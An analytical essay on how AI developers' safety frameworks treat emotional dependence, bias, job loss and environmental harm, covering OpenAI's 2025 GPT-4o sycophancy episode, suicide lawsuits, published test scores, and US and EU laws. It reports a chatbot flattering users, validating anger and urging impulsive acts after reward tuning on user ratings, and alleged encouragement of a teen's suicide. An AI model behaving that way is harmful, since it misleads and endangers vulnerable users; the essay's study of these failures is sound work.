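On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available to 500 million people a week in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

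OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several measures OpenAI uses to reward responses during training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new measure probably weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

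- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Staff who specialise in model behaviour spent time talking to it. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy.
- Safety tests looked for dangerous responses. The ones that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user".
- A small number of ChatGPT users tried it, and they seemed to like it.

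None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company weighed its testers' doubts against its users' approval and decided to launch.

OpenAI's ordinary safety tests shared its framework's focus on attackers, so they missed a harm that didn't involve one.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". (An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results.) The commitment was significant, but OpenAI didn't specify how bad a result would have to be to block a launch.

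### The Raine lawsuit

Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, and many complained when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Later in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, gave him advice about suicide and offered to help write a note, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations.

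OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its reply to the court that November, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides' figures could be correct, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and respond dangerously in another. If the parents are right about the 377 messages, OpenAI could already detect the danger but failed to respond to it adequately.

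### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The last column of the table applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users Altman had announced earlier that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
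|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in distress anyway and some may have found it helpful.

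OpenAI's staff defined the signs to look for in each kind of conversation. They wrote detailed guides, with examples of good and bad responses, and asked outside clinicians to review them. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. Suppose that 0.1% of 800 million users were over-attached, and that a detection system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 720,000 people correctly and 799,000 incorrectly. The company would report a rate of 0.19%, nearly double the true one, and more than half of the people it counted would not be over-attached. A less sensitive system could instead miss most of the people in trouble.

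### The rise from 50% to 97%

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 complied with its rules in 97% of responses, up from 50%, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores as 0.507 for the August version and 0.976 for the October one. On delusions, psychosis and mania, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

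A language model graded these responses against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score low. OpenAI also used the same guides to train and judge the new version. A high score therefore shows that the model learned OpenAI's rules, but it is weaker evidence that users became less dependent.

Human experts found a smaller improvement. More than 170 clinicians helped with the project, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them compared responses from different models. On emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The automated scores imply a 95% fall in failures:

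1 − (0.024 ÷ 0.493) ≈ 95%

The two comparisons use different older models and different sets of responses, so they don't contradict each other. But the clinicians found a smaller improvement, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

The most lasting change was to OpenAI's procedures. OpenAI already tested models for suicide and self-harm risks before release, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests.

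### What happened when scores fell

The first release under the new rules, GPT-5.1, came 16 days later. Both versions did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the models they replaced, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Early data from real users suggested that one version had got worse and the other better, though only the improvement was statistically convincing. OpenAI released both and said it was investigating.

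OpenAI later introduced a harder test in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to draw out bad responses. The table shows the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies, as the company reported in July 2026.

| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% | 75.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
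| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.1% | 85.6% |

Progress was uneven. On mental health, GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 18% of its messages, 12 times GPT-5.4's rate. OpenAI tested recent versions of each model, so the scores may differ from those it saw before each launch, and it designs the test conversations to be much harder than normal use. Still, a company can't assume that a new model will follow the rules as well as the last one did.

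The clearest test of the 2025 promise came on 6 August 2026, when OpenAI updated the models in ChatGPT. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new GPT-5.6 Sol responded acceptably in 90.1% of its messages, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, which means the rate of bad responses tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant. It released the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

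OpenAI had a better argument for launching than in April 2025, because its data from real users now measured bad responses, not mainly whether people liked the model. But in November 2025 the company had warned that such trials are small and the failures rare, so the results have wide margins of error. A trial could therefore miss a real increase in failures. OpenAI had also promised to block launches on the basis of imperfect evidence, even when A/B tests looked good. Without a fixed limit, outsiders can't tell whether it broke that promise or judged the decline acceptable.

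OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" in its July report but gives no number for it alongside these results. The report also describes how OpenAI predicts failures in ordinary use. The new model rewrites the final response in past conversations, and software labels the results. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its mental health rules in about 0.02% of responses, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. Even at that rate, the 2.5 billion prompts a day that ChatGPT received in mid-2025 would lead to 500,000 such responses daily, though many might be minor and the automatic labels are imprecise.

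GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated tests. OpenAI also reports gains on conversations in which no single message reveals that someone may be in danger. Because of Astra's ability at hacking, a danger OpenAI tracks, the company required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. But it has announced no comparable conditions for emotional reliance.

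### Protections for teenagers

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. That month it also began publishing separate results from tests that apply stricter rules for users under 18. For example, the model must not take part in romantic role-play with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

On these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules on emotional reliance in 92.1% of difficult cases, about the same as its predecessor. It scored 80.8% on eating disorders, up from 63.5%. OpenAI reports that Astra improved in all six categories, but the company tested it with protections for teenagers switched on. These protections work in ChatGPT only if the user is known or correctly estimated to be under 18.

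Outside tests have been less reassuring. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The group then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly to the underlying model through the interface for software developers, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. That interface lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, so the figure doesn't show how often teenagers using the app would get harmful answers.

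In November 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, and a Stanford mental health laboratory published tests of four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT. The chatbots often responded well to a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm, but did worse when a simulated teenager revealed symptoms gradually over a long conversation. The testers advised teenagers not to use them for mental health support. OpenAI's newer tests use long conversations because chatbots can respond less well in them.

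Both outside tests came before ChatGPT for Teens, so they can't show whether it works, but they give a reason to check a company's own scores. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm. A month later, outside testers still described long conversations as a serious weakness across the industry.

### The lawsuits by late 2026

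The Associated Press reported seven more lawsuits in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. By 1 December 2026, San Francisco had 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one court manage cases that raise similar questions, but each family still has to prove its own claim.

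One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide. Habib told KQED that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). If Habib is right, a test that looks only for explicit talk of self-harm could miss much of the danger.

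State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that it used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent, rushed its safety testing, and collected children's data without proper consent.

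OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states are following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta over its social media products, so OpenAI faces considerable financial risk.

Some of these cases are about emotional dependence, but there are also cases about medical advice or violence, including 37 claims over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how many people have become dependent on ChatGPT. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI was at fault, and at the start of December 2026, families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

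Lawsuits, however, can force a company to hand over internal warnings and test results and to pay for harm it caused, which system cards can't do. That threat gives OpenAI a strong reason to improve its tests even though its framework doesn't require them. But a court usually acts after someone has been hurt, rather than before release, when a framework is supposed to apply.

### Bias

All three companies have tested for bias, but the tests differ in how closely they resemble real decisions. OpenAI regularly compares ChatGPT's answers to users with male names and users with female names. Anthropic has reported results on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark that is now easy for leading models.

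Anthropic's researchers have also used a more realistic method. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues had Claude 2 make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job, and varied the person's age, race and gender. The model tended to favour women and people who weren't White. Telling it that discrimination is illegal reduced the gaps considerably. Regular testing before release could follow this method, but publishing a research paper doesn't commit Anthropic to repeating the test.

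Google has the most formal arrangement for reviewing ordinary harms. Its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes tests by people independent of the development team. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a senior body, then reviews the results and decides whether to release the model, so it can stop a launch over a harm outside the framework. However, the content rules behind these tests mainly cover what a model writes, such as hate speech, and Google publishes no limit on how unequally a model may treat job applicants.

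### Effects on jobs

Anthropic publishes the most data on how people use AI at work. The first report of its Economic Index, in February 2025, analysed about a million conversations with Claude. In 43% of them, people had Claude do a task for them, and in the rest they used it to improve their own work. A report that September found that businesses using Claude through their own software had it do the task in 77% of uses. Outside economists have used these data to study the fall in young people's employment. But the index describes what happened after a model's release and plays no part in deciding whether to release it.

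OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in September 2025, measures something closer to a capability threshold. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants and customer service representatives. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 that December, it reported that the model matched or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons.

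OpenAI already uses GDPval to measure a model's potential to cause job loss before release, and advertises the result as a reason to buy the model. This weakens the argument that companies can't measure that potential in advance. If a model became similarly good at making biological weapons, OpenAI would have to add safeguards and explain them, but a high GDPval score doesn't require it to do either, or even to publish an estimate of which jobs are at risk.

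Google's economists also study the labour market, and two of them, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, have questioned whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Their argument should be judged on its merits, but Google has an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic has an interest in its research too, since evidence that Claude can do office work may attract customers. Publishing the underlying data, as Anthropic does, lets others check for either kind of bias.

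### Environmental reporting

Google reports far more about its environmental effects than the other two companies. According to its 2025 environmental report, its data centres used 30.8 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than double the 2020 figure. The emissions it counts towards its climate target were 51% above their 2019 level. An outside auditor checks some of the figures. But the figures cover all of Google's business, so readers can't work out how much environmental damage a particular Gemini model caused.

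Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that outside experts analyse its carbon footprint every year, but it gave no total. OpenAI's best-known figure is still Altman's estimate for an average query. These disclosures differ from Google's largely because Google owns most of its data centres and has long reported to shareholders, while Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly rented computing power. This makes their figures harder to collect, but it doesn't prevent a company from publishing the total it already has.

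In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to protect local residents from higher electricity bills caused by their data centres. Anthropic said it would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Keeping these promises would do more to limit bills than a capability test could, but it wouldn't limit carbon emissions.

### How these measures compare with a framework

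The table compares OpenAI's treatment of tracked dangers with what companies do about the four excluded harms.

| | Dangers OpenAI tracks | Emotional dependence at OpenAI | Bias | Job loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical levels, set in advance | "Safety bar" with no published number | No published limit | None | Google has a company-wide emissions target |
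| Power to block release | Yes, until safeguards are ready | Promised in 2025, without fixed conditions | Google's council can block releases; no fixed limit for bias | None | None |
| Senior review | Required | Not required by the framework | Google's council reviews safety results | None tied to releases | None tied to releases |
| Outside review | When OpenAI judges it warranted | Clinicians advise; campaigners run their own tests | Academics test released models | Economists use Anthropic's data | Auditor checks some of Google's figures |
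| Publication | Results for major releases | Scores in system cards | Some scores in system cards and papers | Usage data and work tests | Annual report from Google; little from the others |

The gap in testing and publication between emotional dependence and the harms OpenAI's framework covers has largely closed. OpenAI now routinely tests for emotional dependence and publishes both declines and improvements, even for modest updates. The difference in outside review is also smaller than it seems, because the framework leaves outside testing mostly to the company's discretion.

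The remaining gap is in what the company must do after a bad result. If self-harm had been a tracked category with a 5% limit on bad responses in the simulated conversations, the August 2026 model would have failed, because 9.9% of its responses were bad. OpenAI might still have been right to release it, since the data from real users looked better. But OpenAI would first have had to add safeguards or persuade its Safety Advisory Group that the test was misleading, and then publish the reasoning.

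Tests for bias exist, but no company has committed to a limit, and the routine tests provide little information about bias in hiring or lending. Environmental reporting at OpenAI and Anthropic falls well short of Google's, though a framework for testing models is probably the wrong place to fix that. The gap between measuring a harm and committing to act on it is widest for job loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have good tools for measuring which work their models can do, but neither has said that any result would lead it to delay a release, warn governments or change how it sells the model.

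## What laws require and how a wider framework could work

A law can make a company act on a harm that its framework leaves out, but American laws on frontier AI don't do this for any of the four excluded harms. European rules go further by requiring developers to look for dangers beyond a fixed list.

### Catastrophic risk in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

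The frameworks have to deal with "catastrophic risk". The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, combines a test of size with a test of cause. On size, the model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. On cause, the model must do at least one of these things:

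- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. The three laws differ mainly in how they check on companies.

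| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 in one incident | More than 50 in one incident | More than 50 in one incident |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
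| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

These numbers are far below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. Job loss could easily be large enough to qualify, since 17,000 people who each lost a $60,000 salary would lose just over $1 billion in total. But lost pay is probably not property damage, the dismissals would happen at many employers over many months, and replacing an employee isn't one of the listed acts. Even hundreds of suicides linked to a chatbot would fail to qualify for similar reasons.

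Lawmakers changed the death thresholds without adding any of the excluded harms. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York's law also had a threshold of 100 deaths in December 2025. The 2026 amendment brought it into line with California's.

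The duty to report incidents is just as narrow. It covers only critical safety incidents, which are injuries resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, injuries resulting from loss of control of a model, catastrophes as defined above, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer wouldn't have to report that a teenager had died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbot.

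### Separate laws on chatbots and automated decisions

States address harms outside the narrow scope of these laws through other laws and bills. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in focusing on catastrophes. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, describes other state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. New York has also passed rules for chatbots, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

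California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on job applicants or staff.

These laws support the argument that institutions can divide the work between them, at least for discrimination and emotional dependence. But the laws mostly regulate how a business uses a model. An employer may be liable for biased hiring software, yet the law doesn't require the model's developer to measure the bias before release. The rules on chatbots and hiring decisions also don't cover job loss.

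### The European Union's open list

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with that duty. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

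The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". An appendix gives examples that signatories "will draw upon when compiling the list of risks", and these cover all four excluded harms.

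| Excluded harm | Closest wording in the appendix |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | "non-discrimination" |
| Job loss | "economic security" |
| Environmental damage | "the environment" |
| Emotional dependence | "public mental health" |

"Economic security" is the loosest match, because the code doesn't define it. The term could mean a household's income or a country's supply of computer chips.

The developer has to decide whether each example on this list counts as a systemic risk, based on three essential characteristics: the risk is specific to capabilities at least as great as those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products and services that use the model.

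Job loss fits the requirement about capabilities better than the other excluded harms, since a model that can settle a whole insurance claim threatens more jobs than one that can only summarise it. Discrimination fits badly, because some small, old models are more biased than leading ones. Emotional dependence is somewhere in between, because a simple companion app can encourage it, but a more capable chatbot may be harder to stop using. Environmental damage depends more on how much computing a company does than on what its models can do.

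Unlike OpenAI's criteria, the code treats speed and reversibility only as contributing characteristics, so a gradual harm can still qualify as a systemic risk. A European regulator could argue that job loss qualifies, even though it clearly fails OpenAI's fifth criterion.

If a developer does identify another systemic risk, it has to define an acceptable level of that risk and can't release a model that exceeds it. For the four named risks, the developer has to set measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The code therefore already allows a developer to set a limit on how often a chatbot encourages dependence without describing that behaviour as a capability.

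The weakness is that the company decides which additional risks qualify. It must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report describing how it searched for them. The AI Office can therefore ask why a company excluded job loss or emotional dependence, but the public may never see the answer, because companies have to publish only summaries of these reports, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

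European negotiators disagreed over how much freedom companies should have. The March 2025 draft listed risks to fundamental rights for "potential consideration", and civil society groups objected in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025). Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention". As a compromise, the final code requires developers to consider such risks but lets them conclude that the risks aren't systemic.

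In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting ask the Commission to narrow the scope in another way, by applying these duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. Limiting the duties this way would make it harder to add discrimination but would not necessarily exclude job loss.

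The code's rules on serious incidents are broader than the American ones. If a developer has good reason to suspect that its model led to someone's death, it must report this within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. It has 15 days to report serious harm to mental or physical health, serious harm to the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. These rules could cover individual cases of emotional dependence, environmental damage and discrimination, but a mass layoff isn't a reportable incident in itself.

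### How OpenAI reduces these duties to four categories

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both California's rules and the EU code. The framework uses California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and its four categories are the four risks that the EU code names.

| OpenAI's category | In the Californian definition? | Named in the EU code? |
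|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, including some crimes that a model commits without oversight | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes |

The four categories satisfy California's requirements on scope and the fixed part of Europe's list. OpenAI writes that it has structured ways of identifying systemic risks and consults outside experts, but it doesn't mention in its published account whether it considered mental health, discrimination or economic security. It may have explained this to the AI Office privately.

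The code requires measurable tiers for each of its four named risks, including harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has published none for manipulation. The public document is only a summary of the framework OpenAI uses for European law, so the full version might contain them. If it doesn't, OpenAI seems to be using an exception that the code allows only for other risks.

The document also shows why lowering a severity limit may have little effect. Its definition of harm begins at 50 deaths, but its upper two biological tiers are almost identical to the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. A company can define harm by a much lower death toll without changing what a model must be able to do before safeguards apply.

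### Whether company categories shape the law

The state laws build openly on what companies were already doing. California's legislature found that major developers had established frameworks as "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported enough information. New York's legislature made almost the same finding. Both laws made the practice compulsory but let each company set its own thresholds.

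A California State Assembly committee analysis shows how SB 53 changed during drafting. Lawmakers merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and turned the required safety protocols into "frontier AI frameworks", a name Meta had already used for its own policy. This is evidence that company practice influenced the law's form, but weaker evidence that it influenced the law's list of dangers, because lawmakers also relied on a state working group of experts and on testimony at hearings.

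Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to governments shows that influence also runs in the other direction. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's and would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic chose these because the potential harm is severe and hard to reverse, and frontier AI could plausibly make it possible soon.

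The list of dangers in Anthropic's proposal differs from the one in the company's own policy, so Anthropic isn't simply trying to turn that policy into law. The proposal includes cyberattacks, for which the policy has no threshold, and leaves out chemical weapons, which the policy tracks. The proposal also covers automated research, which the state laws don't list, but only in areas that could worsen the other three dangers.

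The proposal would still keep the scope narrow. Developers would have to explain how they evaluate each of the four dangers, and a government agency could act against a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe in one of them. The agency couldn't use those powers to address mass unemployment or emotional dependence. Anthropic expects that the list of dangers will need to change over time, but the annual review it proposes is about which developers the law should cover.

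California has a similar gap. Every year, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but it is not required to do this for the definition of catastrophic risk. Reviews in New York and Illinois will be broader, because their agencies' annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029, must include any recommended changes to the law.

Anthropic's position on federal law is evidence against the idea that it wants to escape regulation of other harms. The company argues that Congress should override state law only on specific matters, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and only after passing rules at least as strong as the proposal's toughest measures. State laws on chatbots and biased hiring would remain in force.

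The law can also widen a company's list, as the EU did when OpenAI brought manipulation back into a published framework. Company categories therefore influence the law but do not fully determine it. The greater danger is that governments and companies will cite each other's lists as evidence that the scope is right, and nobody will have to explain why other harms are left out.

### New thresholds in the same framework

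The simplest way to widen a framework is to add thresholds for more harms. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might do this. The template always includes the EU's four named risks, and adds others if they arise from a model's advanced capabilities and could have a large, widespread impact. Each included risk gets its own tiers and safeguards. The company also explains in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one.

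METR wrote the template mainly to help companies comply with the EU code, and doesn't present it as its ideal framework. But if developers published why they excluded each harm, they would address one of the strongest criticisms of current frameworks with almost no extra work.

New thresholds would work best for discrimination in particular tasks. A hiring test with 24,024 matched pairs needs 48,048 answers from a model, which would cost about $480 in computing at one cent per answer. The larger burden would be the time senior staff spend choosing limits and arguing over borderline results, which could take attention away from biological or cyber risks.

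The design could fail if companies copied the tiers they use for weapons. Those tiers assume that more capable models are more dangerous, but newer models are often less biased than older ones. A company could also set a limit so loose that no model would ever exceed it.

### A parallel framework with equal authority

A company could instead write a second framework for social harms, with its own thresholds, staff and budget. A separate committee would review each model under this framework, and the company could release the model only if both this committee and the one for catastrophic risks approved it. This would keep the work on social harms from drawing attention away from catastrophic risks.

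No leading developer or lawmaker appears to back this design. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council comes closest, but it has no published thresholds for these harms. The EU code is another useful model because it suggests that an executive who oversees risk management shouldn't also run research or product development.

The main drawbacks would be extra staff and more delays. If each committee independently held back 10% of releases, 19% would be delayed (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The committees could also disagree. One might want to release a new model quickly because it responds better to suicidal users, while the other wants to wait because the model is better at hacking. The chief executive would then have to decide which danger was worse.

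Even with equal formal authority, the social harms committee could easily end up with less influence than the safety group. OpenAI's leaders can already make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group, and they could bypass a second group too. The social harms committee would be especially vulnerable because its advice would more often threaten ordinary sales. It would need a fixed budget and the right to take disagreements to the board.

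### Triggers based on monitoring after release

Some harms appear only after people have used a model for weeks or months. A company could commit in advance to act if monitoring showed that one of these harms had passed a set level. The EU code already requires developers to monitor models after release, for example by collecting feedback and studying usage in ways that protect privacy. At a meeting of the code's signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained how usage data can help companies assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

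OpenAI's argument for monitoring manipulation also applies to emotional dependence. But monitoring is comparable to a capability threshold only if the company also commits to a specific response when the harm reaches a specific level.

Monitoring intrudes on privacy, since someone or some software has to examine personal conversations. It also detects harm only after the harm has begun, so it is a poor substitute for testing when the harm is a pandemic. Monitoring is more defensible for harms that build up slowly, provided the company can still reverse them.

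Monitoring could fail because the developer controls the evidence. It might change its definition of a troubled user or stop looking for such users. The EU code gives independent evaluators free access to models but not to users' conversations. A developer also can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, or recall every copy.

### Impact audits

An outside auditor could check how a company's products affect people. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, children and mental wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for the audit and publish the results. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

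The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* already covers emotional dependence. A version modelled on the Digital Services Act could also cover discrimination and collect evidence on jobs and electricity use. Unlike a test of a single model, it could examine a company's memory features, advertising and pricing, all of which may affect how people use a chatbot.

Illinois's new law requires an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor can have no financial interest in the company, and payment can't depend on the result. But the audit checks only whether the developer complied with its duties on catastrophic risk, so a company could pass even if its framework left out every social harm.

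An audit of social impact would cost more, since the auditor would need economists, clinicians and access to private data. The auditor would also need standards for judging the results. Without such standards, an auditor might be able to confirm that a company held the required meetings, but not whether its chatbot was harming too many people.

Companies might also choose lenient auditors. Anthropic suggests that governments rate the evaluators of catastrophic risk and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, and the same method could work for evaluators of social impact. Weak enforcement is another danger. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software, but Lucas Wright and colleagues found audits from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked.

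### An illustration: a trigger for emotional dependence

The illustrative trigger below combines a test before release with monitoring afterwards. No company or law has adopted it, although some of its starting figures come from OpenAI.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Measure before release | The share of bad responses in long simulated conversations about emotional reliance |
| Level before release | More than 5% |
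| Measure after release | The share of adult users who show signs of attachment that harms their relationships, wellbeing or obligations |
| Level after release | At least 0.18%, if the share with the previous model is 0.15% |
| Response | Delay or stop the wider release, keep the previous model available, fix the problem and repeat the test |
| Reviewer | A panel of outside clinicians that sees the full results, has no financial interest in the company and publishes its decision |

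In the scores OpenAI published in July 2026, GPT-5.5 gave bad responses in 8.5% of messages in the emotional reliance test, so the 5% limit would have required OpenAI to improve it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed narrowly, at 4.7%.

After release, the company would randomly give some users the new model and others the previous one for four weeks. Both groups should contain similar shares of lonely people, so a clear difference between them would probably come from the model. Even a small increase, from 0.15% to 0.18%, would mean 240,000 more people with an unhealthy attachment among 800 million weekly users.

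The company would have to correct for mistakes by the software that looks for signs of attachment. If it caught 90% of real cases, wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, and flagged 0.262% of the people using the new model in total, the true share would be:

(0.262% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.18%

Clinicians would need to check the software's error rates regularly. If it wrongly flagged 0.15% of users instead of 0.1%, the same calculation would give a true share of about 0.12%, well below the trigger.

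With these error rates, the company would need a little over half a million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI could do this with less than 0.2% of its weekly users, but a small developer would have to rely mainly on the test before release.

The response is deliberately moderate because abruptly removing a chatbot, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could distress the people the trigger is meant to protect. The company could instead retrain the new model to encourage contact with friends, or change how its memory works.

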